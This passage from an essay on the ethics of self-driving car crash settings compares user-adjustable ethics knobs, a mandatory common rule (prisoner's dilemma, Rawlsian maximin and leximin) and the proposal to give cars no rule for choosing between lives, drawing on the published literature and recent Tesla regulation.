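Lin (2014), in *Here's a terrible idea*, opposes adjustable ethics settings. A manufacturer might hope that customers who choose their own settings will take the blame for hard decisions. Lin replies that this "merely punts responsibility from manufacturer to customer" and does nothing to help anyone meet that responsibility. It may also leave users worse off than ordinary drivers, because if they could foresee that their setting would injure someone, the injury may in an important sense be premeditated.

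Sandberg and Bradshaw-Martin regard a short line of responsibility as an advantage. Lin's objection doesn't refute this, but it does show that users need to be able to handle the responsibility they receive. A manufacturer has crash data, test tracks and a legal department, while the user has a dial and perhaps a page of explanation, and may give the choice little thought. If the user can't reasonably foresee what a setting will do, giving them all the blame is unfair and benefits the manufacturer, which can foresee it.

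Lin also objects that users could choose bigoted settings, such as one that makes the car hit people of a particular race rather than others. The knob largely avoids this problem because it distinguishes only between people inside and outside the car. The objection applies to any system that lets users write their own rules, and to the proposal to protect relatives in the street. If a car can be set to protect some pedestrians over others, someone has to decide which categories its owner may use.

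Offering a choice does not free the manufacturer from blame either. Contissa and colleagues agree with Lin that if the knob allows an illegal setting, the company that designed it is liable along with the user. The manufacturer still has to decide which settings the knob allows, and that decision would apply to every customer.

### Choice within limits

The usual answer to these objections is to limit the choice. Contissa and colleagues would let each legal system limit selfishness by setting a maximum value of x. With a maximum of 0.6, no user could value a passenger at more than 1.5 times anyone else. The car would then accept a stranger's certain death only if the passenger's chance of dying was above two-thirds, rather than above 1 in 99. In the risk version of the running case, it would always turn right, but in the certain version any setting above 0.5 would still make it turn left.

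A cap makes the proposal much easier to defend but also brings it closer to a mandatory setting. Whoever sets the cap decides how much less a stranger's life may count than a passenger's. If the law set the maximum at 0.5, users could choose to be impartial or altruistic but never selfish. That rule is compatible with Millar's comparison with medicine, since people could still accept extra risk themselves. A minimum might also be needed when children are on board, because they have not volunteered for that risk. Critics say that free choice leaves everyone worse off, and a cap would limit that problem without removing it.

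Under another proposal, the government would mandate a default setting and let users change it within limits. The proposal draws on research into choice architecture, or how the presentation of options affects what people choose. People often keep whatever option they start with, so most cars would behave alike, while users with strong convictions could still act on them. Suppose cars with an impartial default meet the risk version of the running case a thousand times, and one user in ten has switched to a selfish setting. The 900 default cars turn right and kill about 360 passengers, and the other 100 turn left and kill about 80 pedestrians. The total is about 440 deaths, compared with 400 if every car were impartial and 800 if every car were selfish.

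Millar is wary of defaults because a user who never learns that the car has an ethical setting gives up authority over it without consenting, and might have chosen differently if someone had explained it. He would rather have engineers make users activate such settings explicitly. This is in tension with the proposal, because a default keeps most cars alike partly by sparing people the decision. A car could explain the default on first use and ask the owner to confirm it. Some owners would then change a setting they would otherwise have left alone, but that seems acceptable because owners could then be held to their choice.

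A third way to restrain users is to let the car work out the setting. In *A genetic approach to the Ethical Knob*, Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to set the knob at a compromise between passengers' ethical preferences and social values. They used simulated collisions and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. Such a car might avoid the worst extremes, but its user would no longer choose the value of x. The car would be a poor proxy by Millar's standard, and the user could reasonably deny responsibility for a value the network had produced.

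### Driving styles already on sale

Drivers can already choose settings that affect other people's safety, although these settings do not specify whom a car should hit. The owner's manual for Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists five speed profiles: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Sloth, the default, keeps the car under the speed limit. Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max does both to a greater degree. The car keeps the chosen profile for the next drive. The driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

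A faster profile is a small-scale egoistic setting, because the driver saves a few minutes while some of the added risk falls on pedestrians and people in other cars. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, describes a related option that lets drivers set the system to go up to 50 per cent above the speed limit it detects. Where the limit is 60 km/h, that allows 90 km/h, at which a car has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy and needs about 2.25 times the distance to brake. The system still adapts to its surroundings, so it won't always drive that fast.

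Regulators have mostly treated such settings as the driver's responsibility. In October 2025, after drivers posted on social media that cars in Mad Max mode could exceed the speed limit, the US road safety regulator NHTSA asked Tesla for information. NHTSA said that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle" (Claims Journal, 2025). But earlier that month, it had also opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with the driving system, after dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes.

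The Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised in April 2026. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, Tesla must report on the system every month instead of once a year. RDW adds that nearly 40,000 cars had since driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That is reassuring about the system as a whole, but the figures don't separate fast settings from slow ones, so they can't show how much risk a driver's choice adds.

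Tesla defends the speed option by saying that the car may misread a limit, and that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic. Traficom acknowledged these reasons but pointed out that the option also allows deliberate speeding, and that speeding is already very common in Finland. On motorways, the system cannot exceed Finland's maximum of 120 km/h, so users choose within a legal cap. In June 2026, Traficom had still not decided whether to recognise the Dutch approval, and it expected an EU committee to vote on the system in October.

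The menu also varies by country. When Tesla brought the profiles to Australia in June 2026, the Australian electric-car site The Driven listed the four from Sloth to Hurry, but not Mad Max.

Holding the driver responsible makes sense for these cars because a driver who has chosen Hurry can see a child near the kerb and slow down. A passenger asleep in a fully self-driving car can't correct a bad setting, so regulators who allow personal settings in those cars will have to rely much more on the limits they impose beforehand.

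## The case for binding everyone to one setting

Even if the law limited how selfish a setting could be, two cars in the same crash could follow different rules because their owners had chosen different settings. Supporters of a mandatory setting would give every car the same one. The best-known argument for this, in Gogoll and Müller's *Autonomous cars* (2017), starts from premises that a defender of personal settings could accept, and it is based on people's own interests rather than a moral theory.

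### Why free choice may defeat itself

People disagree about how a car should crash, and liberal societies usually leave moral disagreements to individuals. For example, the state lets people decide for themselves whether to eat meat, even though some think it wrong. Applying this approach to cars means letting each user choose a personal setting, which respects users' autonomy and avoids giving governments or carmakers a moral authority that many people would say they lack.

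Gogoll and Müller argue that letting people choose for themselves fails in traffic, because a neighbour's car setting, unlike their religion, changes other people's chance of dying on the way to work. People also meet in traffic repeatedly, and each of them may be in the car whose setting determines the outcome or in the car it hits.

Gogoll and Müller therefore think the choice of a setting has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In the version in Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), the police hold two suspects in separate cells. If only one informs on the other, the informer goes free and the other serves ten years. If both inform, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves two. Each suspect serves less time by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and serve five years instead of two.

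In Gogoll and Müller's example, traffic would be safest for everyone if all users set their cars to minimise harm. But even if a driver is sure that everyone else has done so, she is safer still if her own car puts her life first. If she expects the others to be selfish, putting her own life first protects her from being the only one who makes sacrifices.

Everyone else can reason as Johanna does. Some people would accept a risk for strangers only if strangers did the same for them, and they will change their settings once they notice how many others have chosen selfish ones. In the end almost everyone has a selfish setting and faces more danger than they would if all cars minimised harm. Manufacturers could try to prevent this by agreeing on a standard, but Gogoll and Müller doubt that carmakers worldwide would agree on one their customers did not want. They conclude that a law requiring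 the same setting in every car is in everybody's considered interest.

### Three people in two cars

Gogoll and Müller illustrate the argument with three people in two cars. One travels alone, the other two share a car, and each is equally likely to be in any seat. The cars are in a crash that will kill the people in one of them.

If all cars minimise harm, only the person travelling alone dies. If all cars are selfish, the car that makes the decision saves its own occupants. Each car is equally likely to decide, so half of these crashes kill one person and half kill two, an average of 1.5 deaths. Each person's risk of death is 1/3 if all cars minimise harm and 1/2 if all cars are selfish.

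These figures compare cases where everyone has the same setting. To check that Johanna faces a prisoner's dilemma, we also need to know her risk when her setting differs from the other two people's. The calculation below still assigns seats at random, and each car follows its owner's setting.

Suppose that only Johanna is selfish. A harm-minimising car will not kill two people to save one, so she is in danger only if she is travelling alone, which has a probability of 1/3. When she is alone, the other car decides half the time and sacrifices her; otherwise her own car decides and saves her. Her risk is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

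Now suppose that only Johanna chooses the setting that minimises harm. She has a 1/3 chance of being alone, in which case she dies whichever car decides. She has a 2/3 chance of sharing a car, in which case she dies only if the other car decides, which adds 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Her total risk of death is 2/3. It doesn't matter who owns the shared car, since both settings make it save its two occupants.

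| Johanna's setting | Her risk if the other two minimise harm | Her risk if the other two are selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises harm | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Selfish | 1/6 | 1/2 |

In both columns, Johanna lowers her risk by 1/6 by choosing the selfish setting. Yet when all three do so, each faces a risk of 1/2 instead of 1/3, so this is a true prisoner's dilemma. Her switch also raises the risk to each of the other two by 1/6, so she adds twice as much danger to others as she removes from herself.

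The stakes for any one user are tiny, though. If Johanna has a one in 100,000 chance of ever being in such a crash, the selfish setting lowers her lifetime risk of death by one in 600,000. Many people might give up that benefit to avoid owning a selfish car. Based on their German survey, Krügel and colleagues suggest that the dilemma may be less severe when people think about risks instead of certain deaths.

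So free choice may not end with everyone being selfish, but it would still be unfair to those who aren't. Suppose 30 per cent of a large population choose the selfish setting. In the crash above, a selfish user's risk is then about 0.27 and a harm minimiser's about 0.43. Harm minimisers are in more danger than under a common rule, and selfish users are in less.

This argument also does not justify a single setting for everyone. It gives users a reason to ban settings that push risk onto others, but no reason to stop Johanna, when riding alone, from accepting more risk than harm minimisation requires. Limiting the ethical knob to impartial and altruistic settings would prevent the selfish choices that create the dilemma.

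### People whose places are not random

Gogoll and Müller's figures depend on the assumption that everyone is equally likely to be in any seat. If all cars minimise harm, someone who always rides alone is certain to die in this crash, while someone who always travels with a companion is certain to survive. If all cars are selfish, each has a 1/2 chance of dying.

Let q be the share of these crashes in which a given person is riding alone. That person's risk is q under harm minimisation and 1/2 when everyone is selfish, so the common rule benefits them only if q is below 1/2. For a commuter who drives alone every weekday, q could easily be above 1/2. When two cars with one occupant each collide, the common rule makes no difference, because one person dies either way. The solo commuter therefore loses in crashes with fuller cars and gains only if the other car is empty.

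Gogoll and Müller consider whether a common rule would encourage people to share cars to make themselves less likely to be sacrificed, and they would welcome the reduction in traffic. They also mention that people could pay others to ride with them for protection, but think this highly unlikely. In a crash like the one above, a paid companion would make both themselves and their employer safer because the other car would have fewer people in it, and the person who couldn't afford a companion would die.

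One could reply that the solo commuter should choose a rule without considering how they actually travel. Asking this is reasonable for the sake of fairness, but it changes the argument. Gogoll and Müller describe their approach as contractarian, meaning that they start from what people want for themselves and assume that people really don't know their place in a future crash. The solo commuter does know. Contractualists can still ask them to ignore what they know, because contractualists think a rule should be justifiable from everyone's point of view. But the argument then depends partly on a moral principle, which a selfish commuter may not accept.

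People who never ride in self-driving cars have much to gain from the common rule, but they have no setting to give up in exchange. In the risk version of the running case, a selfish car turns left and gives the pedestrian there a 0.8 chance of death, whereas a harm-minimising car turns right and spares them. If car users bargained only for their own benefit, they could agree to minimise deaths among people in cars while always putting those people ahead of pedestrians. That rule would end the prisoner's dilemma between car users but leave pedestrians no safer.

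Gogoll and Müller leave open whether "all people affected" should include pedestrians or only people in vehicles. Most car users also walk, which gives them some reason to protect pedestrians. But the better argument for protecting a child who walks to school and is too young to choose a setting is that a fair agreement has to include everyone the cars might hit.

### What people would choose without knowing their places

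Suppose, then, that the agreement includes everyone, and that nobody knows which place they will have in the crash. Gogoll and Müller assume that each person should treat all the places as equally likely. In a crash that could affect N people, the risk to someone who doesn't know their place is

risk = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / N

where p₁ is the chance of death for the first person, and so on up to the last. The sum in brackets is the expected number of deaths, so a person who wants the best chance of survival will choose the rule that minimises it. The economist John Harsanyi used similar reasoning to argue that self-interested people in this position would choose utilitarian principles for their society.

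The philosopher Derek Leben starts from the same ignorance but defends a different rule, which he takes from John Rawls. Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance" that hid their abilities, beliefs and position in society. He thought they would choose to make the worst-off person as well off as possible, a rule known as maximin, since any of them might turn out to be that person. *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) turns this rule into a procedure for cars. The car estimates everyone's chance of survival under each manoeuvre and applies maximin to those figures.

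The table applies both rules to the risk version of the running case.

| Option | Highest risk to any one person | Expected deaths | Risk to someone equally likely to be any of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Left | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.133 |
| Right | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.067 |

As before, maximin sends the car ahead. But if the six people wanted to survive and didn't know which position they would be in, they would prefer the car to go right. Each would then face a 0.067 risk of death, a third of the 0.2 risk from going ahead.

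Small differences in risk can greatly change maximin's results. In another example from Philosophical Disquisitions, a car can brake and hit four pedestrians, leaving each with a 0.05 chance of survival, or swerve into a wall, leaving its passenger with a 0.01 chance. In either case, everyone else has a 0.99 chance. Under maximin, the car brakes, and about 3.8 people are expected to die instead of about 1. If the passenger's chance were 0.05 and the pedestrians' 0.01, the car would swerve.

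Being well protected can also be a disadvantage. In the running case, the passenger escapes the truck because turning right carries a 0.4 risk of death. If better airbags reduced this to 0.25, turning right would have the lowest maximum risk, so the car would turn right and expose the passenger to a risk they had previously avoided. Leben doubts that people would give up safety equipment for this reason, as Gurney does about helmets. He also denies that the rule unfairly targets people who protect themselves. He argues that its purpose is to protect the worst-off, and that it is fair by definition if people would choose it behind the veil. This reply doesn't help much when the dispute is about whether they would choose it.

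### When the worst-off are tied

Sometimes the worst-off person fares equally badly under two options, as in the certain version of the running case, where someone dies whatever the car does. Leben originally had the car set aside everyone tied for the worst result and compare the people who were left. In a standard trolley case, where the choice is between one death and five, this left no difference between the options, so the choice would be random.

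In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) replaces that approach with leximin, which removes only one tied person from each option before comparing the next worst-off. In the trolley case, one death on each side cancels out, and the four remaining deaths count against killing the larger group. In the version of the running case where outcomes are certain, leximin rules out going straight ahead and chooses at random between left and right, as a harm minimiser would if it broke ties by tossing a coin.

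Leben changed his mind because his earlier rule could rank two options equally even when one was better for somebody and worse for nobody. He proves that leximin never does this. But neither does harm minimisation, since reducing one person's risk without raising anyone else's always reduces the total. The proof therefore doesn't show that leximin is better than harm minimisation.

People who wanted to escape the prisoner's dilemma could agree on leximin or harm minimisation, so the dilemma also doesn't show which rule to choose. In the crash with three people in two cars, leximin sacrifices the person travelling alone, so it causes one death, just as harm minimisation does.

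The two rules can require different choices when risks are unequal, even if the difference is too small for any sensor to measure. If the four pedestrians and the passenger in the running case each faced a 0.4 risk of death, a car following leximin would steer right, because more people would be in danger ahead. If the pedestrians' risk fell to 0.399, the car would continue straight, with about 1.6 expected deaths instead of 0.4.

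Maximin and leximin also give priority to preventing the worst kind of injury, however many people suffer lesser ones. A teaching handout from the University of Colorado asks whether it would really be better to paralyse 100 children than to kill one other pedestrian. It would be under either rule, as long as death counts as worse than paralysis.

### Keeling's objections and Leben's reply

In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Keeling (2017) questions whether Leben can use Rawls's argument. Rawls was concerned with distributing primary goods, which are things everyone needs whatever else they want from life. Survival is plainly a primary good, but Keeling doubts that a probability of survival is one. If it isn't, the people behind Leben's veil are choosing between gambles, and they need a reason to be so cautious.

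Keeling also points out that leximin would save the larger group if the car had complete information about who would survive. Suppose that in the running case the car had this information for both going ahead and going right, and that the pedestrians' fates were independent of one another. Under leximin, the car would then go right in about 60 per cent of such crashes and ahead in about 10 per cent, and the two options would tie in the rest. Yet when the car has only the probabilities, leximin sends it ahead every time. It would be odd to follow a rule that usually recommends a different choice from the one it would recommend with complete information.

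Another of Keeling's arguments uses the Archimedean property, a standard assumption about rational choice. Roughly, if someone prefers a good outcome to a mediocre one, and a mediocre one to a terrible one, then a small enough chance of the terrible outcome should not stop them from trying for the good one. People act this way when they cross a road to meet a friend, but maximin violates the assumption. Suppose one option gives each of 1,000 people a 0.30 risk of death, while another gives one person a 0.31 risk and the other 999 none. Behind the veil, each person has only a one in 1,000 chance of being the one at risk under the second option. Maximin still requires the first, which causes 300 expected deaths instead of 0.31.

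In his best reply, Leben agrees with Harsanyi that self-interested people who knew the odds should choose the option with the highest expected value. But he thinks the veil should also hide how many people are in each position, so that nobody can work out the odds. In the running case, people would know that someone faces a 0.3 risk if the car goes ahead and someone faces a 0.4 risk if it goes right, but not whether each risk falls on one person or a million. Since they couldn't calculate an average, it would make sense for them to focus on the worst position.

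This reply explains why someone might choose maximin, but it depends on hiding how many people are involved, which seems unnecessary. The veil is meant to stop people from favouring themselves, and someone who knows that four people are ahead, but not whether they are one of them, cannot do that. Leben thinks that people who knew the odds would cooperate less fully, because someone who knew that a disability was rare could discount it. But they would still count the disabled person's interests as much as anyone else's. Leximin also has to count people to break ties, which fits poorly with a veil that hides their numbers.

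A better defence of going ahead might compare people's complaints one at a time. The passenger could object to a 0.4 risk, while each pedestrian ahead could object only to a 0.3 risk. If nobody may add the pedestrians' complaints together, the passenger's is the strongest. Unlike harm minimisation, this approach gives each person a kind of veto, and it partly reflects the idea that a rule has to be acceptable to every individual.

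However, people will be agreeing to a policy, not to the result of a single crash. Suppose the same crash happens six times and each of the six people takes each place once. If the car always goes right, each person faces a 0.4 risk of death in one crash. If it always goes ahead, each faces a 0.3 risk in four crashes and has about a 76 per cent chance of dying in at least one of them. Everyone would have a stronger complaint against going ahead, so even maximin, applied to the whole policy, would require going right. Someone who was always the passenger would still prefer the car to go ahead, much as the solo commuter had reason to reject Gogoll and Müller's rule.

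Leben predicts that a utilitarian car would have fewer collisions overall but that a car following his rule might have fewer fatal ones. This is possible if the people hit in a crash tend to all survive or all die. If that is true of the four pedestrians, going ahead causes a fatal crash 30 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for going right. But going ahead would still cause three times as many deaths overall, and most people behind a veil would presumably care about the number of deaths.

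A common rule could also combine the two concerns. *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) draws on five ethical principles in a single planner. In a simpler version, a car could add the expected deaths to the highest individual risk multiplied by a weight w, then choose the option with the lower total. Going ahead would score 1.2 + 0.3w and going right 0.4 + 0.4w, so the car would go right unless w was above 8. People could therefore give the worst-off person much more protection and still reject maximin's answer in this case.

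Another candidate is based on how moral and legal responsibilities are shared out, rather than on survival chances. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that a car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path if doing so would put others at risk. His rule would forbid going left in the running case. Whether it also forbids going right depends on whether the passenger counts as one of the "others".

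### Equal treatment, predictability and accountability

There are also reasons to want a single setting, whatever rule it contains. With personal settings, the life of the pedestrian on the left in the running case could depend on which neighbour was driving past. A common rule would at least treat the pedestrian the same way whoever owned the car.

A rule that is the same for everyone can still be worse for some people than for others. According to an article published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, any discriminatory effect will spread across many cars if manufacturers standardise their algorithms. Suppose the approved software assumed that a wheelchair user had the same chance of surviving a collision as a pedestrian on foot, when the chance was lower. Every car would then underestimate the danger to wheelchair users. But manufacturers that share software could make this mistake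 even if owners chose their own settings, and a regulator could find and correct it more easily with only one setting to test.

A common rule would also make cars more predictable to each other. For example, two self-driving cars might meet on a narrow road, one carrying three people and the other carrying one, with no time to stop. Either car can prevent a head-on collision by leaving the road. If both are set to minimise harm and each has data on how many people the other is carrying, the car with one person leaves the road and the other stays. If both are set to be selfish, they may both stay and collide. If both are set to be altruistic, they may both leave, endangering all four people when only one car needed to leave. Cars could avoid some of these mistakes by transmitting their settings to each other, but a common rule is simpler.

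Predictability is only a reason to have some common rule, though. If the law always required the car travelling north to give way, the two cars would coordinate just as well, but the wrong one would leave the road half the time. Hübner and White noted that human drivers would find fixed no-go areas easier to predict than harm minimisation.

One setting would also make it easier to hold people to account. If a legislature chooses the rule, victims' families know whom to blame for it and can campaign to change it. The manufacturer remains responsible for ensuring that its cars follow the rule. Investigators can also compare crashes involving different makes of car, because all the cars should have followed the same rule. However, manufacturers may treat compliance as a complete defence. A company that knew the approved rule worked badly in tunnels might say nothing, since its cars were doing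 what the law required. Legislators could reduce this danger by requiring companies to report such problems and by reviewing the rule regularly.

### Is a mandatory setting paternalistic?

Gogoll and Müller argue that a mandatory setting would be in people's best interest even if they would not choose it for themselves. That sounds like the paternalism Millar objects to. Someone might accept that the selfish setting is bad for them on average and still think the decision is theirs to make.

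The prisoner's dilemma answers this well. Johanna hasn't misunderstood her interests. She wants everyone else to minimise harm, and she can't achieve that by changing her own setting, but a law that also binds her can. Fishing crews that support a catch quota are in a similar position. Each crew would do best if only the others had to obey, but they may still vote for a quota that applies to everyone.

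This answer doesn't work for the solo commuter, who may be worse off under the common rule. Supporters have to justify the law instead by the protection it gives other people. That isn't paternalism either, because the commuter's setting can kill strangers. But supporters should then admit that the law will leave some people worse off.

The objection is much stronger when a mandatory setting stops someone from being generous. Suppose a passenger riding alone would rather have the car hit the truck, with a 0.9 chance of dying, than turn towards a pedestrian, who would have a 0.8 chance of dying. A harm-minimising car would turn towards the pedestrian. A law that requires this protects the passenger against their will by endangering the pedestrian. It slightly lowers the total expected harm, but it's difficult to see who could complain if the passenger got their wish, except perhaps someone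 who depends on them.

Leben's own view of consent supports an exception here. He rejects all paternalism and says a person's stated preferences should replace a machine's default assumptions about what they value. In medicine, he would let a competent patient refuse life-saving treatment. He leaves consent out of his algorithm for cars because nobody has time to consult passengers or pedestrians just before a collision. But a passenger could choose, before setting off, whether to take on more of the risk.

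People who dislike the common setting might decide to drive themselves. Bhargava and Berkey (2016) argue in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* that, under certain plausible conditions, driving an ordinary car instead of riding in a self-driving one would become as wrong as driving drunk. A ban on making and selling new ordinary cars would then be justified. They argue that the main reasons for compulsory vaccination would also support compulsory use of self-driving cars.

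As with drunk driving, the state could justify banning ordinary cars by the danger to others instead of the driver's own good. But if it also imposed a crash rule, people who objected to the rule would have no car they could use in good conscience. They could still take a bus, but someone in a remote village might not have one. The case for allowing some choice of setting is therefore stronger where people have no real alternative to a self-driving car.

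### Agreeing on a rule when people disagree about morality

Gogoll and Müller hoped to avoid moral disagreement by appealing to people's interests. But the dispute between Leben and Harsanyi shows that moral disagreement returns when people ask what counts as a fair agreement. If people behind the veil know how many others are in each position, they choose harm minimisation, and if they don't, they may choose maximin. Someone who thinks a car must never swerve into a bystander, as Hübner and White do, may reject both.

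*Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* uses a different part of Rawls's work to address this. In a free society, reasonable people hold conflicting religious and philosophical views, so the answer to a basic political question must be acceptable in principle to every reasonable citizen, whichever of these views they hold. Lawmakers should therefore look for an "overlapping consensus", meaning moral beliefs that people with different outlooks share for their own reasons.

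On this approach, a legislature couldn't require harm minimisation simply because utilitarianism is true, even if most legislators were utilitarians. It could appeal to the equal worth of every life, which almost everyone accepts, but Leben and Scharding accept that too and would still program the car differently.

An overlapping consensus might still exclude the worst settings. In the running case, the selfish car turns left, a harm-minimising car turns right, and a maximin car goes straight ahead. If the pedestrian on the left is on the pavement, people who would protect bystanders also forbid turning left. Supporters of harm minimisation, maximin and bystander protection could then all vote for a law against the selfish setting without first agreeing on a theory.

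They would then have to choose between going straight and going right. A legislature could settle this by a vote, as it does many other questions on which citizens disagree, and change the rule later if the results were bad. People on the losing side usually accept such decisions about tax or speed limits, but they may find it harder to accept a car killing someone on their behalf when they believe it had no right to.

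## The case for giving cars no rule for choosing between lives

Legislators who cannot agree whether a car should go straight or turn right could instead require that no car's software choose between people. Bracanović defends this no-setting proposal by arguing that both alternatives are worse.

He rejects personal settings because he thinks most users would choose selfish ones. Kantians see acting from selfish motives as the opposite of acting morally, and utilitarians object to giving some people's interests extra weight just because they are in the car. Cars with selfish settings would also kill more people.

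A mandatory setting is impartial, but it takes the decision away from the passenger. Bracanović thinks the state would replace people's moral judgement with an algorithm in the situations where they most need to use that judgement. The setting would also sacrifice some individuals to save others. He argues that a referendum would not remove these objections, because a majority can be wrong about this, as it can about capital punishment.

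The point about autonomy also counts against his own proposal. If the law forbids cars to choose between lives, a passenger who would rather hit the truck than a pedestrian can't tell the car to do so, and therefore has no more say than under a mandatory setting.

### A lottery that could pick anyone

Bracanović argues that even utilitarians have their own reasons to reject a setting that minimises deaths. He starts with a version of Foot's organ case, in which doctors could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor to the hospital. He says most utilitarians would not kill the visitor, because people who heard about it would distrust doctors and avoid hospitals, and more might die in the end.

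In *The Survival Lottery*, Harris has two dying patients propose a lottery that would turn this killing into a public institution, with a computer picking the donors. Bracanović thinks a mandatory setting would work much the same way. It would kill a pedestrian who happened to be outnumbered on one street but would have lived had she crossed another. He expects the resulting fear to outweigh the lives saved, especially because nearly everyone uses the roads every day.

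Harris had already rejected this objection, replying that the chance of being picked might be lower than the chance of dying on the roads, a risk most people don't worry much about. He accepted that seizing unwilling donors would cause distress, but his two patients answer that fewer deaths would mean less distress overall. A car doesn't have to seize anyone, so this source of terror doesn't arise in traffic.

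The hospital visitor is also safe until the doctors act, whereas in a crash dilemma the car will endanger somebody whatever it does. Road users already face a random risk of being that person, and the setting lowers it. In the risk version of the running case, going right instead of ahead cuts that risk by two-thirds for someone who could be any of the six people. The lottery is closer to the case of a pedestrian on the pavement, who was safe until the car turned. That supports keeping cars off pavements, but it isn't a reason to stop minimising harm among people already in danger.

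Bracanović anticipates the point about lower risk and answers that supporters of the lottery could say the same, yet people would still dread it. He adds that people may care more, perhaps irrationally, about making their own life-or-death decisions than about statistics. That may well be true of the lottery, but it doesn't show that people would feel the same about cars. He also says he is pointing out a similarity, not predicting how people would react. But a utilitarian needs that prediction, because fear can outweigh lives only if people actually feel it.

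We can estimate how much fear it would take to outweigh the lives that settings save. In *Self-Driving Vehicles, Autonomy and Justice*, Bracanović (2024) supposes that self-driving cars without settings cut annual deaths from 100 to 50, and that settings would save another 25 people. Suppose this happens in a region of a million people and each person saved gains 40 years. The settings would then add 1,000 years of life annually, or about nine hours per resident. To cancel that gain, fear would have to be as bad for each resident as losing nine hours of life every year. If dilemmas were so rare that settings saved only one person a year, the figure would fall to 21 minutes.

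So a mild worry shared by many people could outweigh the benefit of a setting when that benefit is small. Only the fear that the setting adds counts, though, since people may also fear cars without one.

The additional fear would probably be greatest if the software used personal data. Bracanović imagines a setting that considers people's health, age, profession and criminal record, and makes decisions nobody can explain. The public might reasonably suspect discrimination or corruption. That is a good reason to keep such data out of the car, but a setting that only estimates each person's risk of injury doesn't need most of it.

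Singer (1977), in *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, rejects the lottery for a different utilitarian reason: pooling a risk gives people less reason to avoid it. Someone who ruined their heart by overeating could get a new one from a person who had eaten sensibly. Similarly, a group of pedestrians who stepped out without looking could shift the danger to a careful passenger. But those pedestrians would still face ordinary crashes in which no car can swerve to save them, so they would have almost as much reason to look.

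Singer also thinks that making the lottery voluntary would answer the objection that it is unfair. This is harder to do in traffic because passengers can refuse to ride in a car with a certain setting, but pedestrians can't opt out of encountering one.

### The lives the proposal gives up

Bracanović concedes that a mandatory setting would prevent more deaths than his proposal to have no setting, and he ranks personal settings last. But he argues that having no setting does far less moral damage than a mandatory one. He says that how people save lives also matters, which is why many reject torturing kidnappers or paying ransoms even when it might work. He also thinks it unfair that a car following a setting would kill someone only for being in the wrong place at the wrong time.

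The four pedestrians in the running case are also in the wrong place at the wrong time. If a car with no setting hits them, all four have the same complaint. The comparison with torture is also weak, because the police can refuse to torture anybody, but a car in a crash dilemma has no manoeuvre that leaves everyone safe.

It is also unclear whether a selfish car or one that brakes in its lane would come second. In the running case, the selfish car turns left and causes 0.8 expected deaths, while the braking car causes 1.2. The order changes if the truck is ahead and the four pedestrians are to the left, because the selfish car may then hit all four to save its passenger. Which policy leads to more deaths overall depends on how common each kind of crash is, and Bracanović offers no data on that.

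In the 2024 paper, he adds an argument from justice. A setting that only counts lives treats passengers and pedestrians alike, although passengers gain more from self-driving cars, are better protected and bear no responsibility for how the car behaves. He imagines four people riding home from a party in a car that must sacrifice them or kill three construction workers on their way to work, and a setting that only counted lives would have the car kill the workers.

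This is a fair objection to counting everyone equally, but it supports a rule that favours pedestrians rather than having no rule. If the three workers were straight ahead, a car that braked in its lane would hit them too.

### Whether a car can lack a setting

A self-driving car's software determines what the car does when it is about to crash. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that impartiality only rules out certain ways of deciding, such as by age or gender. The car still needs a rule for where to go. An ethics setting is such a rule, so every car has one. The no-setting proposal makes sense only as a demand that this rule not compare the people the car might hit.

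The table applies three possible defaults to the running case, with harm minimisation for comparison.

| Default | Who is in danger | Deaths, certain version | Expected deaths, risk version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | The four pedestrians ahead | 4 | 1.2 |
| Choose a direction at random | Any of the six people | 2 on average | 0.8 |
| Follow traffic rules and spare those who obey them | The four, if only they broke the rules; the one on the left, if only that person did | 4 or 1 | 1.2 or 0.8 |
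| Minimise harm | The passenger (in the certain version, the passenger or the pedestrian on the left) | 1 | 0.4 |

Braking in lane is the most plausible of the three defaults. Davnall adds several points to the argument about tyre grip. A swerving car may spin and take the impact on its side. In a 30 mph impact, a driver has about a 3 per cent risk of death if the collision is frontal and 25 per cent if another vehicle strikes the side. Pedestrians can also more easily predict the path of a car that stays in its lane. A car's sensors detect a crowd from the side and may miss people standing behind others, so a car that swerved towards what it detected as two people to spare three might hit four.

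Hölzer (2025), who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, reaches the same conclusion from an engineer's point of view in *Enter Technico*. He thinks cars should brake by default until they can reliably estimate the extra risk of swerving. He cites a UN regulation on automated lane-keeping that lets a car swerve only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for its occupants and other road users, causes no collision and doesn't force another vehicle to brake harder than it can manage. In the running case, swerving left or right would not meet these conditions.

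The risk to the four pedestrians if the car brakes in lane depends on how much speed it loses. Davnall quotes research that found a pedestrian is more than five times as likely to die when hit at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h. If the 0.3 risk in the running case were the risk at 50 km/h, slowing to 30 km/h before impact would reduce it to below 0.06. A car programmed to minimise harm would then also brake in lane, as it would at any risk below 0.1. This supports braking in lane as the default, but only by comparing people's risks, which the proposal to give cars no ethical setting was meant to avoid.

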